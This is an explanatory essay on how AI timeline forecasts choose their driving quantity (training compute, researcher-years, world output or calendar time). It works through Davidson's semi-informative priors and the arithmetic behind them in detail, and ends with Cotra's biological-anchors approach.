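# Choosing input metrics for AI timeline forecasts: compute, economic output and population

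## What an input metric does in an AI forecast

Nobody can directly measure how far AI is from human level, so forecasters usually pick a quantity that they believe drives progress, such as the computation used to train AI systems, the number of researchers or the size of the world economy. They project this quantity, called the input metric, forward to estimate when it will reach the amount they think human-level AI requires. The choice of metric matters because the candidates grow at very different rates. The computation used to train the largest AI systems grows severalfold each year, while the world economy takes more than two decades to double.

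### What the forecast is a forecast of

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that much of the disagreement about dates comes from people predicting different things.

Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition allows several routes. AI systems could do the whole job of human scientists in developing the technology behind such a transition. They could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half the world's wages. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons could drive the transition. Readers tended to take the term to mean something much milder, closer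 to business talk of a "4th industrial revolution". In response, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The chart shows a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than from the Black Death or either world war.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a milestone defined by ability. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson defines it as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Expert surveys often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence, which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes human-level AI from economically valuable AI, and notes that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly thought of AGI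 as an AI that can generate $100 billion. Transformative AI (TAI) and AGI could also arrive at different times, because a system that is superb at a few kinds of science and poor at everything else might be transformative without being general.

Different definitions of AGI can shift a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The survey's median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

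A forecaster can choose the input separately from the milestone. Computation can be used to date TAI, AGI or a less ambitious milestone, and a forecaster could also try to date AGI with the number of researchers or the calendar. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast from training computation aimed at TAI, but *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her report, suggests that she would probably have used the same estimates of the computation required under a somewhat different definition. Changing the milestone can still move the date a long way, even if the input stays the same. The best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* is that AGI needs 10,000 times more effective computation than AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. An input that grows fivefold a year takes nearly six years to cover that gap.

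### From a quantity to a date

To make an input-based forecast, a forecaster measures the input today, projects its growth, and estimates how much of it the milestone requires. The forecast date is when the projected input reaches that amount.

AI revenue gives a simple, though not very reliable, example. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the revenue of the leading AI companies in late 2025 at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually, and extrapolates to when it would reach $100 trillion, which is on the scale of the whole world economy. That 5,000-fold increase would take ln(5,000)/ln(4.1), or about six years, so revenue would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031.

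The AI Futures forecasters give the method some weight, but they note that revenue trends change all the time and that it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI, which is a problem for the third step. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* challenges the second step, projecting that the growth rate of AI revenue will fall by around 30% each time revenue doubles. Applying that slowdown to the AI Futures starting figures lengthens the forecast from six years to roughly a century, even though the measurement and the requirement stay the same.

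Most serious forecasts count something closer to the research itself, and a few units recur. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of computer arithmetic. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train one AI system. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms, so a better algorithm counts as if it were extra hardware. A researcher-year is one researcher working for one year, and gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. An anchor is the fact or trend a forecaster uses to set the requirement. Cotra took her anchors mostly from the human brain and its evolution.

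### Extrapolating by date

A forecaster can also do without an input metric and extrapolate an AI capability over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. On software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forecaster extends this trend, decides what time horizon the milestone corresponds to, and finds the year the trend reaches it.

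Extrapolating AI progress by calendar date treats time itself as the input, so every year counts equally, however much is spent in it. This works well while the underlying inputs grow at a steady exponential rate. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, a straight line against the date is also a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and past data fit both equally well. The two give different forecasts once compute growth speeds up or slows down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that if compute growth slows in line with OpenAI's own spending projections, a time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that extrapolating by date also leaves out two things that could speed up progress, AI accelerating AI research and each doubling of the horizon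 getting easier than the last.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, draws a slightly different contrast, between extrapolating from what AI can do and reasoning from the resources a task demands. His example of extrapolation is the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, extended their answers, and concluded that reaching it would take a century or longer. His example of resource reasoning is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 combined an estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^16 operations a second, with the falling price of computation and forecast human-level AI for 2029. Erdil thinks extrapolation often does better on tasks that AI already performs passably, and resource reasoning does much better on tasks it cannot yet perform at all. That seems right, but resource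 reasoning requires an estimate of how much of the resource the task needs, and that estimate is often the least certain number in the forecast.

### Why requirements come as multiples

Since nobody knows the requirement well, forecasters tend to state it in multiples, often orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson chose percentage steps over absolute ones because, he argues, only percentage steps reflect deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of effort that AGI will take.

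A calculation by Erdil shows how much a forecast can depend on the scale of its input metric. He supposes that developers must spend some unknown amount of computation before they find algorithms as good as the brain's. The total so far is perhaps 10^30 FLOP at the high end, and he takes 10^45 as the ceiling. He spreads his probability evenly over the 15 orders of magnitude in between. If cumulative computation grows 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, it covers three of those 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. He then halves this to allow for the model being wrong. Had he spread the probability evenly over FLOP instead, the same growth would have covered about a trillionth of the range, and the chance of success would have been practically zero.

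On a scale of multiples, an input's growth factor is what matters. The same growth rate can be stated in several ways. For example, the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the growth of training compute for leading language models as fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Now suppose a forecaster knows the requirement only to within a factor of 1,000. The highest plausible figure is 1,000 times the lowest. If the input grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time between reaching the low figure and reaching the high one is

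ln(1,000) / ln(*g*) years.

The input's present level drops out. It affects when the range begins but has no bearing on how wide it is.

| Annual growth of the input | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 6 months | 0.60 | 5 years |
| 11% | 6.6 years | 0.045 | 66 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 0.013 | 234 years |

The rows use rounded versions of real growth rates. Epoch AI's current figure for training compute is slightly higher than fourfold and would give just over four years. Davidson used 11% for growth in the number of AI researchers. The world economy grows at about 3%. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

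Every row of the table uses an uncertainty of a factor of 1,000, but the factor could differ between inputs. Someone forecasting from world output may have grounds for a much narrower range. But at 3% growth, even a factor of two leaves a range of 23 years. To match the five years in the top row, they would have to know the required output to within 16%.

### What makes an input worth using

An input metric is worth using if it causes AI progress, people can measure and forecast it, and its link to capability is stable. Fast growth alone is not enough. Nobody should believe a forecast based on the number of podcasts about AI, even if that number grew fourfold a year and gave the same five-year range.

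Economic output's biggest weakness as an input metric is causation. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that a speed-up in world economic growth would be an effect of advances in AI and is very unlikely to be their cause. He compares forecasting AI from output to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperature, which moves with fuel use but is an effect of it.

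Forecasters often have to settle for a metric they can measure. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute that AI research has ever used, but he used the largest amount that had gone into a single system because the total is harder to measure and forecast. He also found no direct count of growth in the number of researchers. Indirect sources, such as conference attendance and published papers, gave him estimates from 3% to 21% a year, and the 11% comes from the source he preferred. In the formula above, 3% growth gives a range 234 years wide, and 21% gives one 36 years wide.

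An input metric helps a forecast only if it is easier to predict than AGI itself. Compute is fairly predictable a few years ahead, because chips and data centres take time to build and their construction can be observed. It is harder to predict further ahead. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the pace of training compute. Leading companies' compute can grow faster than the total for a while if they take a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, their share may be large enough within a few years that their growth depends much more on total production.

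The stability of the link is the hardest of these to check in advance. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Its trend for training compute shows no matching jump, only a single rate of fivefold a year from 2020 on. A forecaster who had fitted scores to training compute before the change would probably have predicted a much slower rise in scores than the one that followed.

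### Three jobs for economic output

World output deserves separate treatment because it turns up in AI forecasts in three different jobs, sometimes within one argument.

It can be the driver. David Roodman's growth model, for one, projects GWP itself from its long history.

An input metric can limit another driver. Economic output, for example, can limit compute because somebody has to pay for the chips. Cotra assumed that spending on a training run would never exceed 1% of the largest national economy. Once spending reaches such a ceiling, compute can grow only as fast as economic growth and improvements in chips allow. If the economy grows 3% a year and chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI finds, compute grows about 1.5-fold a year and takes 16 years to increase 1,000-fold. This limit is becoming a practical concern. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at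 close to $1 trillion a year and thinks that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

An input metric can also define the milestone being forecast. Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Growth of 2% or 3% a year would rise to 20% or 30%, and the economy would double in under four years.

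People confuse the roles a metric can play in a forecast without noticing. Kokotajlo reports hearing that TAI is very unlikely because world growth has stagnated over the past century or so. This objection applies to forecasts that use output as the driver. It has little bearing on forecasts based on compute, where output helps set the budget before TAI and changes as a result of TAI afterwards. He has also heard that anyone who gives TAI a 50% chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025. This argument treats growth, which defines the milestone, as an early warning of it. He replies that new abilities may take years to spread widely enough to affect output.

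In the oddest case, economic output is both the driver and the milestone. The third step is then to extend the growth curve until it is steep enough and call whatever made it steep transformative AI (TAI). Nothing in the calculation of the date refers to AI. Kokotajlo reads a date for TAI off Roodman's curve this way, but advises against relying on it.

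## One prior counted in years, researchers or compute

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a fairly clean test of how much the choice of input matters. Davidson used much the same statistical method with three measures of the effort put into AI to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. His central estimates were 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years and 15% using training compute. These estimates use data up to the end of 2020, so they are not current odds.

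Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people take as the start of AI research. Since then, this person has received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI. They know nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by a certain year. The answer is a prior, a starting probability that other evidence can then raise or lower.

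### Laplace's rule and its unit problem

The simplest prior of this kind comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown probability of success, and initially assumed every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Under the same assumptions, after *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

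To apply this to AGI, let each calendar year since 1956 be a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%. That leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks 20% is too high because the same rule, applied at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month. Under the rule, the first trial has a 50% chance of success however short it is, so dividing the decade into more trials raises the estimate.

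The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that the unit of time stops mattering after some decades. If there is no AGI before 2028, the rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 whether one counts in years or in days. Davidson agreed, but replied that the answers converge only after a period in which AGI was very likely under the rule.

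He also showed that someone who was less optimistic about AGI in 1956 could end up more optimistic in 2020. Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule. Under the rule, 64 straight failures are very unlikely, so by 2020 this person should be more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and their chance of AGI by 2036 drops below 2%. If they had started with a 1/100 chance of success in the first year instead of 1/2, their belief that AGI is impossible would rise only to 29%, and their chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%.

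### The four choices and the formula

Anyone who applies Laplace's rule to AGI makes four choices, usually without noticing. Davidson makes each of them explicitly:

- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.
- The start date says when failures begin to count as evidence.
- The first-trial probability is the chance, before any failures, that the first trial produces AGI.
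- The number of virtual successes sets how fast failures lower that chance. Fewer virtual successes mean a faster fall.

In the calculation above, the choices were one year, 1956, 1/2 and 1.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). For example, if the first-trial probability is 1/100 and there is one virtual success, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1/200. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/1100, which Davidson finds much too large a change. With ten it falls only to 1/110, which he finds much too small, since a century of failure would be somewhat surprising if the yearly chance were 1/100. He favours values of *v* from 0.5 to 1 and mostly uses 1.

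With one virtual success, the chance over several trials has a simple form. After *n* failures, the next trial fails with probability (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is therefore

(*N*+*n*−1)/(*N*+*n*) × (*N*+*n*)/(*N*+*n*+1) × … × (*N*+*n*+*m*−2)/(*N*+*n*+*m*−1).

Each denominator cancels with the numerator after it, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

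**P = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)**

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2, for which the formula gives 16/81, or about 20%, as found earlier. Before any trials have failed, P is exactly 50% for the next *N* − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of AGI within 299 trials.

To choose *N*, Davidson looked at four kinds of precedent. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build, and listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he took 1/50 as an optimistic reading and 1/300 as a conservative one. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a ceiling of about 1/130 a year. He also wanted a number that would not predict implausibly many breakthroughs if applied to every ambitious technical project of 2020, which suggested a ceiling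 of 1/100. Finally, mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures a year. His data on conjectures were the best of the four, but he thought them the least relevant to AGI. He settled on 1/300, with a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

With *N* = 300, 64 past failures and 16 years to come, the formula gives

16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 = 4.2%.

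On these numbers, the 64 years of failure lower the forecast by less than one percentage point. Without them it would be 16/315, or 5.1%. They therefore give little support to the argument, which people sometimes make, that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. Anyone who forecasts a figure near 1% has to believe that AGI looked extremely hard before the research began.

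### Counting researchers

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's alternative trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He gets this from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if ideas get harder to find. Davidson assumes that φ is below 1 because the number of researchers rose exponentially in the 20th century while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. If φ were 1 or higher, that growth rate would have risen as the number of researchers grew.

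Moving A to one side and adding up over time gives

A^(1−φ) / (1−φ) = δR,

where R is the total of researcher-years so far. A is therefore proportional to R raised to the power 1/(1−φ), and a 1% increase in R always raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for instance, the power is 2 and the technology improves by 2.01%. Davidson then adds an assumption that the equation does not supply, that every 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Together these make each 1% increase in researcher-years one trial.

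The added assumption is a judgement, but the obvious alternative, counting every researcher-year as a trial, looks worse. At 11% annual growth, total researcher-years would multiply 5.3 times between 2020 and 2036, so about 81% of all trials up to 2036 would fall in those 16 years. When Davidson applied Laplace's rule to single researcher-years, it gave a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. Oddly, even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort and constant failure, a forecaster counting this way would consider AGI just as likely in the following year as before.

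With percentage steps, a workforce growing at a constant rate produces the same number of trials every year. Counting researchers then works like counting years on a faster clock. To find out how much faster, Davidson asked what growth rate his estimate of 1/300 a year had taken for granted. He used 4.3%, the average growth of the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. One year of growth at 4.3% counts as one trial, so AI research, growing at about 11%, gets through 11/4.3 = 2.56 trials a year. The 64 past years become 164 trials and the 16 future years become 41:

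41 / (300 + 164 + 41 − 1) = 41/504 = 8.1%.

Davidson's own calculation, which uses much finer steps, gives 7.9%.

The forecast doubles because AI research grew faster than research in general. The size of the field makes no difference. If AI research had grown at the same 4.3% a year, counting researchers would have given the same 4.2% forecast as counting years. If the better benchmark is 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual fields in his data, the forecast falls to 5.1%. His growth estimates for AI research range from 3% to 21% a year and give forecasts from 3.2% to 11%.

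If the workforce grew at one steady rate before and after 2020, P cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast that growth is, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances. To get a higher P, a forecaster needs an input that will grow faster in the future than it did in the past, or a reason to ignore some of the past.

### Counting compute

For compute, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to train a single AI system. The reasoning follows the researcher case, with this record amount replacing total researcher-years in the equation.

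He starts the count from the computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought 11 orders of magnitude more. Spending on the largest training run had also risen, to about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3, which adds 6.7 orders of magnitude and brings past growth to 17.7. He assumes that a dollar will buy another 100 times as much computation by 2036. In his conservative case, the largest training run then costs $100 million, and compute grows by another 3.3 orders of magnitude. In his aggressive case, it costs $100 billion (misprinted as $100 million in his table heading), and compute grows by another 6.3. At the fivefold annual growth given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, compute would grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude in under five years.

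To convert between compute and research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 over seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, and total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. So he treated one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of compute. He notes that the true number could be higher, since researchers also contribute in ways this test does not measure.

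Compute has grown by 17.7 orders of magnitude since 1956. That is about 59 doublings, which count as 11.8 doublings of researcher-years. At the benchmark growth rate of 4.3% a year, researcher-years double every 16.5 years, so this compute growth counts as about 194 calendar-year trials. Future compute growth counts as 36 trials in the conservative case and 69 in the aggressive one.

| Input, counted from 1956 | Past trials (*n*) | Trials to 2036 (*m*) | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
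|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 164 | 41 | 8% |
| Compute, $100 million run by 2036 | 194 | 36 | 7% |
| Compute, $100 billion run by 2036 | 194 | 69 | 12% |

Averaging the two compute cases gives a little under 10%, not far above the figure for researchers. Compute has grown far faster than the research workforce, but the five-to-one exchange rate offsets most of the difference. If a doubling of compute were worth as much as a doubling of researcher-years, the two cases would give 13% and 22%. At ten to one, they would give 4.4% and 8.1%.

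### Where the 15% comes from

Davidson's central estimate for compute is 15% because he averaged this calculation with three others that use estimates of the computation in human brains and in evolution.

One of the three, the lifetime anchor, gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run reaches 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a brain performs in its first 30 years. If the count starts in 1956 and the two spending cases have equal weight, this gives a probability of 12%.

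The evolutionary anchor puts even odds at 10^41 FLOP, Ajeya Cotra's estimate for the whole of animal evolution. Davidson starts this count much later, when a training run first used 10^21 FLOP. That is about two weeks of a brain's computation, and he supposes that developers would need to run a human-level system for at least that long to get it working. The formula works in orders of magnitude too, with *N* − 1 replaced by the 20 that separate 10^21 from 10^41. GPT-3 had already covered about 2.5 of them. The conservative case is then

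3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 13%,

and the aggressive case gives 22%.

The remaining model does not use trials. It spreads 80% probability evenly over the same 20 orders of magnitude and assigns the other 20% to requirements above 10^41 FLOP. This gives 15% in the conservative case and 29% in the aggressive one.

The evolutionary anchor gives a higher chance than the lifetime anchor, even though it puts the requirement 17 orders of magnitude further away. Davidson explains that this is due to the late start date. The lifetime anchor gave about even odds of AGI by 2020, so the failure to build it counts heavily against success soon afterwards, while the evolutionary anchor has hardly any failures to count.

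Moving its start date back to 1956 roughly halves the result. On Davidson's figures, a dollar then bought a little under 10^6 FLOP, about 35 orders of magnitude short of the evolutionary requirement. The conservative case becomes 3.3/(35.2 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 6%, and the aggressive case becomes 11%.

Changing the input from researchers to compute explains only part of the rise from 8% to 15%. With the same start date and first-trial probability, compute gives just under 10%. The rest of the rise comes mostly from later start dates and more generous assumptions about how much compute AGI needs. A later start also raises the researcher forecast, though less dramatically. If failures count only from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, Davidson's central researcher estimate rises from 8% to 10% and his high-end estimate from 15% to 25%.

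### Counting the years before 1956

One could also argue for starting the count much earlier, because people have tried to save themselves work for as long as there have been societies, and AGI would complete that project. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a failed trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%.

Weighting all years equally assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered the same chance of inventing AGI as a year in the 1990s. Davidson therefore gave earlier years less weight, using three measures. He set the average weight of a year between 1956 and 2020 at 1, so the count for recent decades stayed the same.

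| How earlier years are weighted | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 168 | 2.9% |
| Percentage growth in gross world product | 220 | 2.7% |
| Percentage growth in French GDP per person | 139 | 3.1% |
| No weight before 1956 | 0 | 4.2% |

The case for population is that twice as many people should make twice as much technological progress. Economic growth is a better sign of progress, but estimates for the ancient world are poor. French output per person is meant to track technology itself. Davidson chose France because it has usable data and was fairly close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. Each measure is more relevant than the one before it, but less certain.

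All three reduce nearly seven thousand years to a couple of hundred trials, because the world had far fewer people and much slower growth before 1956 than after. Adding those trials to the existing denominator of 379 brings it to between 518 and 599, and the forecast varies by less than half a percentage point across that range. The choice matters more with a first-trial probability of 1/2, for which the forecast would range from 5.3% to 7.3%.

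In this calculation, Davidson uses population and world output to determine how much past failure to count, but does not project either forward to find a date.

### The combined forecast

Davidson gave each of the three inputs 30% of his initial weight and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He divided the compute share between three of the models above and assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion. He then updated the weights because AGI had not been built by 2020, reducing the weight of models under which it was fairly likely by then. The table redoes his calculation using the formula.

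| Model | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Compute, five doublings to one | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

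Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives 7.4%. Davidson's own total is 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. The evolutionary anchor has less than a fifth of the weight but contributes almost two-fifths of the total, so the combined figure depends a good deal on one late start date.

His low estimate is about 1%. For this he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, gives compute no weight and puts 20% on AGI being impossible. His high estimate is 18%, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates, and $100 billion spent on the largest run. His estimates for AGI by 2100 range from 5% to 35%, with 20% in the middle.

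The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than the choice of input does. At 1/300, the forecast is 4% when counted in years, 8% in researchers and 15% in compute, less than a fourfold increase even with the late start dates included. With calendar years as the input, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%, a sixfold increase. Davidson thinks values outside 1/3000 to 1/50 would be hard to justify, and across that range the calendar-year forecast goes from 0.5% to 12%. Epoch AI's guide to his report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), also puts the choice of historical precedents among the most important parts of the framework, along with the increases that come from counting researchers and compute.

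The two choices also interact. When an input grows quickly, *n* and *m* become large compared with *N*, and the forecaster's initial scepticism matters less. A forecaster who starts at 1/3000 gets 0.5% when counting calendar years, but 8.1% when counting compute, if they treat a doubling of compute as equal to a doubling of researcher-years and expect a $100 billion training run. A sceptic about AGI who accepts compute as the right input therefore has to give up much of their scepticism, unless they also think that compute matters little compared with research.

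### Was there ever a first trial?

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, rejected the idea of trials itself and called the model worthless. The commenter argued that inventions do not have a constant chance of success from the start. The earliest attempts have practically none, and later ones have little more until the prerequisites are in place, after which success is almost inevitable. In the commenter's example, thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, but by the later 19th century there were dozens of working designs. On this view there is no clear first trial, and assigning a probability to one does not help estimate the chances of later attempts.

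Another commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of filament materials and could have found carbonised cotton early or never. The critic accepted that constant odds might describe a short search like Edison's, but not the whole history of attempts to make a light bulb.

The critic is right about how inventions happen, but this may not damage the forecast, because Davidson's probabilities describe what an ignorant observer should believe, not physical chances. If AGI becomes inevitable at some sharp threshold and nobody knows where that threshold lies, the observer still has to spread their probability over the possible places. Davidson argues that his trials are just a convenient way to produce such a spread, and that one can judge the spread without believing in the trials.

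He does accept that the model gives too high a chance of AGI in the first few years. One remedy is to start counting later, say in 1966. He also tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. Success is then nearly impossible at first, and its yearly chance rises for some decades before slowly declining. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century of research at about 25%, as in the original model. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with 100, compared with 4.2% originally. The forecast rises because the century's total is fixed, so probability removed from the early years moves to later ones.

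That result holds only if the observer does not know how many of the achievements are still missing. Suppose someone had concluded in 2020 that three independent achievements remained, none of which researchers had managed since 1956. Even with the generous 20% that Laplace's rule gives each one, the chance of getting all three by 2036 would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So Davidson's reply works for his isolated observer, but not for someone with good reason to believe that several separate breakthroughs are still needed.

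### Ignoring the evidence of progress

Davidson deliberately left out the capabilities of AI systems, and he lists this among the framework's weaknesses. He acknowledges that for some people, the most important evidence is how close AI is to human level and how fast it is improving. He expected this evidence to lower the forecast for the years just after 2020, since the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. Other evidence could raise the later figures. Surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his for the coming decades, and Cotra's draft report on training compute gave slightly higher ones.

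The framework has one simple way to account for the state of the technology: ruling out AGI in some years. If there is no AGI by the end of 2025, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. In his exchange with Sempere, he put it at about 4% if there is none by the end of 2028. The estimate falls because fewer years remain and there are more failures to count.

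Each year without AGI therefore lowers the forecast by the same amount, even if AI systems improve enormously that year, unless the improvement attracts more researchers or money than Davidson had projected. This is why the 4.6% is no better than the 8% as an estimate for someone in late 2026. It accounts for five more years without AGI but not for anything AI systems learned to do in those years, and it still relies on his projections from 2020 for researchers and spending.

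## Training compute as the driver

Davidson took his figure for the computation in evolution from his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose own forecast relies much more heavily on compute. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation training transformative AI (TAI) would take, and then when a developer could afford it. Her median date was 2050. The forecast shaped much of the discussion of AI timelines in the early 2020s, although Cotra warned in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that the numbers were "very much in flux".

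Earlier forecasts of when AI would arrive also compared computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec made one in the 1980s, and Kurzweil's 1999 forecast rests on the same idea. Both estimated when an affordable computer would match the brain's speed, whereas Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train such a system, which takes far more computation than running it.

### From the brain to a requirement

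All of Cotra's estimates start from the brain's computing power. Davidson reports that Joe Carlsmith put this at about 10^15 FLOP a second, which gives 10^24 FLOP over a brain's first 30 years. Davidson used that total without adjustment for his lifetime anchor. Cotra expected AI to learn less efficiently than a child, so she set the median for her own lifetime anchor at about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

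The evolution anchor, the computation in all of animal evolution, is the other extreme, about 10^41 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that practically all of this comes from nematodes because these worms are so numerous.

Several anchors in between assume an AI that uses about as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, to estimate how many examples such an AI would have to learn from. The total training computation also depends on how long each example lasts. If the AI has to work for an hour before anyone can tell how well it did, each example takes 3,600 times as much computation as a one-second example. If it has to work for a year, the factor is about 30 million. Cotra included short, medium and long versions of this anchor, and a separate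 anchor based on the amount of information in the human genome.

Ajeya Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the biological anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's summary. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized AI with training examples lasting hours to days.

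### From the requirement to a date

In Cotra's 2020 model, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and this amount doubles every 2.5 years up to a limit of 10^24. Hadshar summarises her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The price of computation had recently been falling more slowly than in earlier decades, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology. She also expected a one-off sixfold gain from specialising chips for AI. She had not interviewed any hardware experts, and thought that, of all her estimates, the price forecasts were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

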